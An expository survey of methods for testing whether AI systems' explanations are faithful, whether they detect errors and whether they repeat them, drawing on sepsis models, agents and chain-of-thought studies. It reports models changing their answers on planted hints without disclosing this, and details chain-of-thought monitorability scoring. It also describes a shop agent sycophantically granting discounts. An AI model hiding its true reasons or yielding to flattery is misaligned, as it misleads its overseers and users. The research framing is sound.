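# Evaluating whether prediction-based AI systems explain their decisions, detect their mistakes and avoid repeated harm

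## What is being tested: explanation, error detection and repetition

A prediction-based AI system bases its decisions on a learned predictor, which is software that estimates something unknown from patterns in past examples. Hospitals use such systems to estimate which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Chatbots and coding assistants run on language models, which estimate what text comes next. Some robots and game-playing programs estimate the result of a possible move. When one of these systems makes an error, the people who depend on it usually want to know whether its explanation matches what drove the decision, whether the system detects the error, and whether the same error stops happening.

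### From prediction to decision

A prediction does nothing until some further rule turns it into an action, and that rule can be bad when the prediction is good.

For a hospital risk score, the rule is mostly a threshold. One widely used example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes its second version, which combines 66 features of the patient's record into a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means higher risk, but the score is not a probability, so a score of 25 does not mean that 25 in 100 such patients will develop sepsis. Each health system chooses the threshold at which an alert prompts a clinician to consider treatment. Display rules matter too. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*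 reports that the first version's alert appeared only when a doctor or nurse opened the patient's chart.

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far (the context), it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A decoding rule then picks either the most probable token ("greedy" decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and the process repeats with that token added to the context. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a command of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has probability 0.72. When the model runs inside an agent, a surrounding program called the harness reads the command, executes it and adds the result to the context. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) points out that almost every harness also copies in the command itself word for word, even when it failed.

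The third kind of system uses a learned "world model" to predict the consequences of its own actions. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes the usual cycle. A planner proposes several sequences of actions, the world model predicts where each would lead, and a scoring rule scores each predicted future. The agent carries out only the first step of the best-scoring sequence, then observes the result and plans again. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) cites a variant, MuZero, a game-playing program that uses its learned model to search a tree of possible moves.

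A prediction-based system can fail because its predictions are wrong or because the rule that uses them chooses badly. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) separated these causes in a simulated robot arm by replacing the learned world model with the simulator itself, which made every prediction exact. The planner looked five steps ahead, and its scoring rule favoured whichever sequence of actions came closest to the target. The arm succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% of the time when it was twenty steps away. Closeness to the target is a poor guide when the arm must first take a detour, such as positioning its gripper before grasping. With the learned model, the arm succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so a better predictor would have made almost no difference at that distance.

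Sepsis alerts can fail in the same way. Many hospitals let staff mute alerts temporarily, and Tuttle and colleagues modelled an eight-hour mute after each one. The alerts' ability to separate higher-risk from lower-risk patients fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, although the underlying scores had not changed. They think this probably happened because an early false alert mutes a later true one.

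One bad outcome does not prove that a prediction was wrong, because a patient with a true sepsis risk of one in ten will sometimes develop sepsis. Measuring calibration, the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right, therefore requires many cases.

An error is a departure from some standard of correctness, while a harm is damage to somebody. When Tuttle and colleagues judged every prediction separately, they found about 24 false alerts for each true one, but the model was running silently and no clinician saw them. On a live ward, the same errors would take up staff attention, and staff might learn to ignore the alerts. A correct prediction can also lead to harm, for example when an alert rightly prompts antibiotics and the patient turns out to be allergic. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which rates language-model agents, scores compliance and harm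 separately. The second-ranked agent scores 0.94 for compliance and 0.47 for harm.

### Three questions with separate answers

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let one of its language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that staff repeatedly talked it into giving discounts. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius replied in warm agreement, and after more discussion it announced that it would eliminate discount codes. Within days it was offering them again, although it had tools for keeping notes.

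Anthropic did not test Claudius's explanations, but suppose Claudius had written that it gave a discount because the customer asked for one. If an experimenter reran the conversation without the request (a counterfactual, or changed version of the input) and the discount disappeared, that would be good evidence that the explanation was faithful. Claudius would then have correctly explained its mistake and acknowledged it, but the discount codes would still have come back. An error can also stop without the model explaining or detecting it, for example if a programmer removes the discount function from the checkout.

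I would put limited weight on the acknowledgement, in any case.

Claudius admitted the error only after a person pointed it out, and Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to go along with users. That willingness could explain both the discount and the apology for it. It would be stronger evidence of error detection if Claudius flagged a mistake without being prompted.

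*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. For example, a sepsis tool might list fever and a fast pulse as its grounds for an alert, and most doctors would accept that explanation. If the score actually rose because a colleague had just ordered a blood culture, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and it hides the fact that the tool is reacting to what the staff already suspected. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

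*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of themselves are plausible by default because of how developers train the models. Checking whether the explanations are faithful to the decision process is harder, since nobody can observe that process directly. Researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

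### Places to keep a lesson

"The system has learned from its mistake" can mean at least five things, depending on where the lesson is stored. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods for language-model agents this way and covers all but the last of the places below.

A system that retries a task may not store any lesson from its failure. In a plain retry, the same model tries again. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, Kansal and colleagues found that allowing three tries instead of one raised the share of tasks solved by 10.9 percentage points, but the agent was no different afterwards. "Learned" here means only that one of several attempts succeeded. With greedy decoding, the attempts may not even differ, because an identical context yields an identical action. Gumaan found that deleting the failed attempt and starting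 again from a clean context was the worst for repetition of the harnesses he tested.

A lesson can also be stored as text in the current session's context. It then affects the model's later predictions until a new session starts without that text. But the text can make the model more likely to repeat a mistake. In Gumaan's tests, recording a failed command and its error message raised the probability of repeating that command from 0.06 to 0.54, measured over a fixed set of four candidate actions. The models were very small (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters), so the figures may not apply to current commercial systems.

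Stored notes remain available after the session ends. The model and its file can then be said to have learned together, but only if the relevant note is in the context when the model needs it. Claudius's return to discounts shows that being able to store notes is not enough to prevent a repeated mistake.

Training can put the lesson into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. This comes closest to the everyday sense of "learned", though the resemblance is limited. Kansal and colleagues store each lesson in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and leave the original weights unchanged. The original model makes the first attempt at every task, and the system applies an adapter only after that attempt fails. The lesson therefore makes recovery more dependable but does not prevent the first mistake. Of the repairs that worked at a first encounter with a task,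 67.3% also worked at the second and third, compared with 42.9% for plain retrying, in which the agent retained nothing.

Finally, the developer can change the system to reflect what people have learned. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the new Epic model was fine-tuned on each site's past patients before it went live. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up report on its shop, describes newer models, better tools and a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory.

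### Counting repeats

Measuring repetition takes some vocabulary. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from start to outcome. A failure mode is a recurring type of mistake, as opposed to one occurrence of it. An exposure is an occasion on which a given mistake could occur, and a single episode may contain several exposures or none. The repeat rate is then a conditional probability:

repeat rate = P(the system makes the mistake | the occasion is an exposure, and the system has made this mistake before)

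To estimate it, divide the number of repeats by the number of later exposures. The denominator matters because a total of errors can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. Take an invented shopkeeping agent that has already granted one unwarranted discount:

| Month | Requests for an unwarranted discount (exposures) | Discounts granted (repeats) | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
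| 2 | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 3 | 20 | 6 | 30% |

Errors fall by 70% over the three months, even though the agent first stays the same and then gets worse. When there are very few exposures, an agent can also avoid errors by chance. If each request carries an independent 20% risk of error, an agent that has learned nothing still has a 51% chance of making no errors over three requests. It takes 14 requests to bring that chance below 5%.

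Discounts at Anthropic's real shop fell by about 80% after Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, was given a second AI agent as its manager. But customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, and the report gives no count of their requests, so the repeat rate is unknown. The manager also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Whether the mistake became rarer therefore depends partly on whether it is defined as giving discounts or giving away revenue.

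Published measures of repeated error use different denominators. In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), 115 of an agent's 142 verified failures (81%) resembled at least one later failure, despite the lessons added in between. This result is discouraging for written lessons, but a share of failures cannot give a repeat rate. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) comes nearer to one. It tests household agents that must remember, for example, that a drawer was locked. Its Error Recurrence Rate divides the recurrences in each episode by the number of decision points where memory matters, caps the result at 1 and averages over episodes. An episode with one decision point therefore counts as much as an episode with nine. If the agent repeats an error at the single point and at none of the nine, the measure gives 50%, whereas pooling all ten decision points gives 10%.

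Experimenters can also create exposures instead of waiting for them. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a failure, such as an agent that computes a total and stops without saving the report, and builds "sibling" tasks that keep the suspected trigger but change the surroundings. A spreadsheet analysis might become a database query whose result still needs saving. *ProbeAgent* attributes the error to the agent's behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of three or more siblings, and to the original task if it never recurs. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) guarantees the exposure by cutting a recorded episode off just before a known failure and letting the agent continue from there. Its failure avoidance rate is the share of these cases in which the agent avoids the mistake.

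What a study can establish depends largely on how much the investigator controls. Intervention experiments change an input or a passage of the model's written reasoning and check whether the decision changes. This gives direct evidence about causes, but only for the changes tried. Prediction tests measure whether someone who has read an explanation can predict the system's decisions on related inputs. Success shows that the explanation is informative, but not that it is faithful. Experiments with people measure whether explanations help users catch wrong predictions. When the experimenter already knows the errors, tests can measure rates of detection, diagnosis and recovery. Theory and simulation can bound the harm an agent does while it learns, if their assumptions hold. Repeated-attempt experiments compare a system's scores with and without practice, which measures improvement but does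 not necessarily show which mistakes went away. Staged repeats come closest to measuring a true repeat rate, but in artificial settings. Hospital audits and recall records cover real patients and vehicles, but the investigator controls very little and may not know how many exposures there were.

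## Intervention experiments: does the explanation report what caused the decision?

A tester could check whether the blood culture order caused the sepsis alert in the earlier example by deleting the order from the patient's record and running the tool again. If the alert disappears, the order was a cause, and the explanation, which listed only fever and a fast pulse, left it out. If the alert stays, the order may have played no part, or it may have been one of several grounds that were each enough to trigger the alert, in which case the alert would disappear only if the tester removed them all.

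The experiments below follow the same logic. Most disputes about them concern side effects, because a deletion or an added sentence can disturb a system in ways unrelated to the cause being tested.

### Deleting what the explanation marks as important

Explanations of image classifiers are usually attribution maps (also called saliency maps), which score each pixel for its contribution to the decision. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the classifier's confidence. A steep fall suggests that the classifier relied on those pixels.

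But a photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike the classifier's training data, so confidence may fall because of the black patches rather than the missing content. Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They rank the pixels of every image by the map's scores, blank out the highest-ranked ones, train a new classifier on the altered images and measure its accuracy. Because the new classifier was trained on images with blank patches, a loss of accuracy should come from lost information. On artificial data where they knew which features were informative, accuracy held steady until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

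Some popular attribution methods did poorly on ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied the test to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. With DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed, so a classifier could do without the pixels that these methods ranked highest.

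That does not quite prove that the original classifier did not use them, because retraining produces a different model, which can learn to use features that the first one ignored. And if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge.

Later researchers found that information also leaks through the deletions themselves. If someone cuts a dog out of a photograph, the hole is still shaped like a dog. A successor called ROAD therefore fills the holes with estimated values and skips the retraining. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) then found that the blurriness of a map biases both ROAR and ROAD. This fits the CIFAR-10 study, where smoothing one method's maps was enough to bring its score level with the best methods' scores. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) describes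 another leak. Pixels with negative scores are deleted last, but once the other pixels are gone, they can become the main evidence for the correct class, and the retrained classifier then does unexpectedly well.

Researchers still use deletion tests, now with more controls. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) regenerates the input without the suspected content and compares the effect with that of deleting the same amount at random. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) applies deletion tests to language models, removing 5% of the tokens at a time and recording how often the predicted class changes. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scores a new attribution method on three classifiers with ROAD, a deletion test, and also measures how well the attribution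 map overlaps the object in the image. The overlap measures are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water and would score badly on overlap.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared the values that experimenters use to replace deleted pixels and found that none removes the information without also making the image unlike those the classifier was trained on.

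### Scrambling the model

An attribution map can look convincing without explaining anything about the classifier's decision. An edge detector, for example, traces the outline of a dog without using a classifier, and an attribution method might do much the same. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing a classifier's weights with random numbers. The weights hold everything the classifier has learned, so the map should change. Their simplest example is a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each input, is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. In real networks, they randomised all the weights together, then layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. A 
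second test compares the maps of a classifier trained on correct labels with those of one trained on shuffled labels.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) recounts that Guided Backpropagation and the related Guided Grad-CAM turned out to be independent of both the weights and the training data, although they had done well on other measures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result for Guided Backpropagation depends on the images. The method passed on composite pictures containing, for instance, a digit and a shape, where the experimenters knew which object determined the label. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, and the map could still show incorrectly how the classifier used them.

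Researchers still use this check on new image models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a model called HiT and found that the maps changed a lot when the weights changed.

A more contentious recent use of randomisation tests is on sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into thousands of "features" that people or other models then label. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from a language model with random weights can get interpretability scores surprisingly close to those from a trained one. A readable label is therefore poor evidence that the model learned or uses the concept. *SAEBench* (2025) reported more encouraging results. Most of its measures that rely on labelled data separated trained from random models, though automated interpretability scores differed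 only slightly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 when the researchers used the features to edit the model's behaviour. If random directions support edits equally well, a successful edit does not confirm that the explanation identified the right feature.

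### Planting a hint

Many language models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that precedes the answer and is naturally read as an explanation of it. The usual way to test that explanation is to add something to the prompt that may change the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this method, using biasing features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention why. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that, in that study, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

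Young then repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The procedure goes like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no hint. Young used 498 questions, mostly at university level or above.
2. It answers the same question with a hint pointing to a wrong option, chosen at random.
3. The hint counts as influential only if the answer changed and the new answer is the hinted one.
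4. For influential hints only, a judge reads the chain of thought and decides whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

faithfulness rate = influential hints acknowledged / all influential hints

For example, a hypothetical model answers 100 questions. When hints are added, it keeps its original answer on 60, switches to the hinted option on 30 and switches to another option on 10. Its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 21 of the 30 switches to the hinted option, so its acknowledgment rate is 70%. The other 70 questions are excluded from the rate, regardless of what the reasoning says about the hint.

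In Young's experiment the text hints were influential 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. Individual models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash, from ByteDance) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Size explained almost none of the variation. The kind of hint mattered a good deal, and so did the method of judging:

| What the hint claimed | Influential hints | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4 as judge) | Acknowledged (keywords, then three other judges) |
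|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

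The keyword stage accepts any chain of thought that contains a phrase such as "the professor believes". The Claude judge was stricter because it had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. On the professor hints, the two methods' results differ by 43 points over the same texts. The methods also rank the models differently, with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B first by keywords and seventh by the Claude judge. A small difference between two models' faithfulness rates therefore means little unless the same judge scored both, and it may mean little even then.

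DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, which shows how much the set-up matters. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The 69.7% figure also comes from reasoning that many users never read. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS-120B, the count found them in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers.

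*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with 11 models mentioning hints in 20.7% of the trials that contained one. Those trials include ones where the model ignored the hint. A model that ignores a hint and doesn't mention it has not misreported its reasons, so the figure measures only how often models mention hints and cannot be compared with Young's.

When Mehta also instructed the models to look for hints and report them, they did so in every trial. But in a control of 220 trials with no hints, they still reported one 68.2% of the time. In a separate comparison, the instruction cut accuracy by 15.9 points. The 68.2% figure may be too high, because Mehta detected acknowledgements with a word list that included "hint" and "observe". If Mehta used the same list for the control, a reply like "I observe no hints" would have counted as a false report. The experiment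 still shows why a test of whether models disclose hints needs to include trials without hints.

### Artificial hints and unmentioned causes

The rates at which models acknowledge planted hints do not transfer to ordinary use, where users rarely paste in a stolen answer key. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so the measured rate depends heavily on which hints the tester chooses. The experiments still show that a model can change its answer because of something in the prompt and leave that out of its written reasoning. Young also cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues that found unfaithful reasoning without planted hints.

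The artificial setup also lets researchers check whether an explanation omitted the true cause of an answer, which they can't do in ordinary use because nobody knows the true cause.

A hint that the model never mentioned may not have affected its answer. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint. Some answers would have changed anyway, because the model was about equally likely to give either of two answers and any change to the prompt could switch it from one to the other. In those cases, an explanation that leaves out the hint is faithful.

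Young's sixth manipulation gives a rough estimate of how often answers switch by accident. It added no text and only reordered the options so that the target came first, and the answer moved to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs, about 3%. If accidental switches are about that common, they hardly affect the results for hints that moved answers in half of all runs. They could matter for the earlier-conversation hint, which had the lowest acknowledgement rate and was influential in only 11% of runs. Up to about a quarter of those cases might be accidents.

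### The monitorability score

Guan and colleagues (2025) proposed a score that accounts for such coincidences. It measures whether a monitor, usually a second language model, can tell from the chain of thought that a hint influenced the answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation and its limits.

Let p₁ be the share of runs with the hint that give the hinted answer, and p₀ the share of runs without the hint that give the same answer. Then

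R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint can have caused. Suppose the model gives the hinted answer in 40 of 100 runs with the hint and in 10 of 100 without it. R is 0.75, so the hint caused at least 30 of the 40.

Now suppose the monitor flags 24 of the 40, or 0.60. A perfect monitor might flag only the 30 that the hint caused, so Guan and colleagues divide the monitor's rate by R and cap the result at 1, which gives a sensitivity of 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. Specificity is the share of runs that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. They measure it separately for runs without the hint (say 0.95) and for runs where the hint was present but the model answered otherwise (say 0.90), then take the geometric mean, about 0.92. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains that without separate rates, a monitor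 could score well merely by not flagging runs that have no hint.

monitorability = sensitivity × specificity = 0.80 × 0.92 ≈ 0.74

The score is accurate only if the monitor's flags fell on answers that the hint caused. In the example, 10 of the 24 flags might have fallen on answers that the model would have given anyway. The monitor would then have caught only 14 of the 30 answers caused by the hint, a sensitivity of 0.47, and the score would be 0.43. Fu and colleagues prove that Guan and colleagues' sensitivity is an upper bound on the true detection rate, and that the pessimistic calculation gives a lower bound. The gap between the bounds can change a conclusion. Fu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to describe how hints affected it. On logic problems with planted answers, a version of the score based on the upper bound rose by 12.45 points, while the version based on the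 lower bound fell by 6.22.

Faithfulness concerns the relation between the text and the process that produced the answer. Monitorability concerns what a particular reader can infer from the text, and a sharper monitor can raise it without any change to the model. A chain of thought can give useful evidence of misbehaviour while explaining the answer badly. Conversely, Mehta's instructed models disclosed every hint that was there but would score poorly on specificity if the 68.2% is anywhere near right. (Simulatability, which Normalized Simulatability Gain and CHIVE measure, is different again: it concerns the reader's ability to foresee the system's other decisions.)

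Published monitorability scores for small models are middling. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked two such models through reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for answers that a program can check. Across four mixtures of training data, average monitorability peaked between 0.54 and 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and between 0.39 and 0.57 for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Most of the gain came in the first 300 training steps, and monitorability did not reliably rise with skill. Training on following instructions helped most, whereas training Qwen3-4B on science questions alone made it harder to monitor on code.

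Xiong and colleagues also investigated what caused the gains. They attribute them mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, not to a greater influence of the written reasoning on the answer. A model can apparently become easier to monitor without its answers depending more on its written reasoning.

### Removing and corrupting the reasoning

Experimenters test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) introduced most of these tests. The experimenter can cut the reasoning short and make the model answer, insert a mistake and let the model continue from there, or replace all the reasoning with filler such as dots (described in Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought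 Faithfulness under Optimization*). If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should change. Another test rewords the reasoning without altering its meaning, in which case the answer should stay the same.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence of reasoning at a time from the output of 16 models. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, this changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 88% of the time, but for most general-purpose models it did so less than 18% of the time. They also presented each sentence alone. GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about a film review that called something "very, very slow", and any one of them was enough to get the verdict "negative".

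Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative, which is sometimes too harsh. If a model writes that 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and then that 9 × 2 = 18, the 9 still appears in the second step after the first is deleted. The same redundancy problem affects ROAR. It may explain their odd result with Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5, where written reasoning as a whole raised accuracy on GSM8K from 2% to 96%, yet removing a single step changed the answer only 1.4% of the time.

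A high rate of changed answers is also ambiguous. Nvidia's Nemotron-Ultra changed its answer after 89% of step removals but solved only 43% of the problems. Its answers may just be fragile, and a rewording control would help to test this. The result also does not fit well with the claim that reinforcement learning is what makes steps matter, since Basu and Chakraborty class Nemotron-Ultra among the models without such training.

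Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, deal with part of the redundancy problem by corrupting one step, such as changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, and deleting everything after it. They then measure a change in confidence, which can reveal an effect too small to change the answer. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus that of its best rival, and the measure is the percentage of the margin that the corruption destroys:

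NLDD = 100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|

If damaging the reasoning shrinks the margin from 4 to 1, NLDD (normalized logit difference decay) is 75. If the margin grows from 4 to 6, NLDD is −50, which means the model was more confident in the right answer with the damaged reasoning. Ye and colleagues first divide every margin by the typical spread of the model's logits to compare models fairly, but that constant cancels out of the ratio.

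Their main finding is a "reasoning horizon". They report that corrupting a step does the most damage 70 to 85% of the way through the chain, and that later steps have little effect or a harmful one. They suggest that developers could prune the last 15 to 30% of the chain. Their detailed results support this only loosely. They tested three models on three tasks, and the damage peaked within the 70 to 85% range in only three of the nine combinations. On the maths problems, the peak came at step 5 or 6 of 8. On 16-step logic puzzles, it came at the last step for two of the three models, which left no later steps to prune.

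The design also biases the comparison, because corrupting a late step leaves all the earlier ones intact, and these may already be enough for the answer, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and each task had 100 examples. The horizon is therefore a hypothesis worth testing on larger models, and it does not yet justify shortening explanations.

One of those models, Google's Gemma-2-9B, got 99% of the logic puzzles right, but its NLDD was −52.5 (95% confidence interval about −58 to −46.5). The other two models had NLDDs of roughly 21 and 84 on the same puzzles. Gemma evidently did not get its answers from the steps it wrote, however sound they looked.

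### When the measures disagree

GPT-OSS-120B was included in both kinds of test. In Young's experiment, it acknowledged 84.9% of influential hints, the second-highest rate among the twelve models. In Basu and Chakraborty's, removing a step of its reasoning changed its answer 10.9% of the time on maths and 0.3% on film reviews. These results are compatible, because a model can mention an influence in text that its answer does not depend on, but reading only one of the papers would give the wrong general impression.

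Sun and colleagues tested the disagreement more systematically by training models to do well on one measure and checking the others. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought, scored them on the chosen measure, and trained the model towards the best one. With four corruption measures, three models and two training methods, they could check 72 times on each of two question sets whether an untargeted measure also improved. It did so 45 times on one set and 51 on the other. If training on one measure had no systematic effect on the others, about 36 would have improved by chance.

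Some of these measures conflict by design. A model that changes its answer after any small change to the text will score well when the experimenter inserts a mistake and badly when the experimenter only rewords the text. A developer's claim that a model's reasoning has become "more faithful" therefore means very little unless the developer names the measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the doctoral thesis that includes this study, likewise concludes that no single metric is sufficient across tasks.

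One kind of intervention worked better as a training target than editing the text. The experimenter makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether the answer changes. Training models to do well on this measure also improved their scores on the text-based measures in 24 of 30 cases on the first question set and 23 of 25 on the second. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend it, though they tried it only on multiple-choice questions and on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It also requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial systems seldom have.

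## Prediction tests: does the explanation let an observer foresee other decisions?

Simulatability is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the system's decisions on related inputs. A doctor who believes that the sepsis alert in the earlier example depends on fever will expect a lower score for a similar patient without a fever. If the score depends on the blood culture order instead, her prediction will often be wrong.

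A simulatability test needs no access to the system's weights. The tester changes an input, collects the observer's prediction, then runs the system to see whether the prediction was right. The observer has to predict the system's decision even if that decision will be wrong, so the test also works on unreliable systems.

### Scoring the gain

Observers can often guess a decision without an explanation, because two similar patients, for example, usually get the same diagnosis. The tester therefore asks the observer to predict the system's answer to a changed question twice, once after seeing the original question and the system's answer to it, and once after also seeing the system's explanation. The difference in accuracy between the two predictions is the simulatability gain.

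The same gain is harder to achieve when the observer is already doing well. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, so the observer makes 30% fewer errors. The same six-point rise from a starting accuracy of 50% gives an NSG of only 0.12. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means the observer did worse with the explanation. The measure is unstable when starting accuracy is close to 100%. If an observer already gets 98 of 100 predictions right, one more correct prediction raises NSG from 0 to 0.5.

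The result also depends on how the tester changes the inputs. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which a model's output says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer has to know what weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include. Automatic edits can also produce impossible cases, such as a cancer patient in her thirties who went through menopause at 40 or later.

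### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues avoided impossible cases by taking both records in most pairs from real tables of data. They paired records that differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol, and used a template to turn each record into a short description. Six of the seven datasets had yes-or-no questions about heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, staff leaving a company, income and bank marketing. The seventh contained generated dilemmas for self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs.

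Eighteen models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families answered the questions and explained their answers. Five language models served as observers. Explanations raised the observers' average accuracy for all 18 models, with NSG between 11% and 37%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. Bigger models had higher NSG within the Qwen family, but the commercial models showed no such trend. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28%, lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 34%.

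These averages combine very different results. NSG was 43% on the diabetes questions and 6% on the self-driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the explanations of some small models made predictions worse, with Gemma 3 12B scoring −30%.

In a comparison on the Qwen models, observers usually predicted better from the explanation in the final answer, which averaged 135 words, than from the chain of thought, which averaged 722. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the longer text may make the relevant factors harder to find. Their prompt also told the models to list the most important factors in the explanation, so the explanations came close to telling observers what to look for.

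No explanation could bring NSG to 100% if the model answers the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by running two models repeatedly. An observer who always predicted Qwen3-32B's most common answer would have reached an NSG of 78%, but they measured 36%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had a cause other than inconsistent answers.

### Explanations that misled every observer

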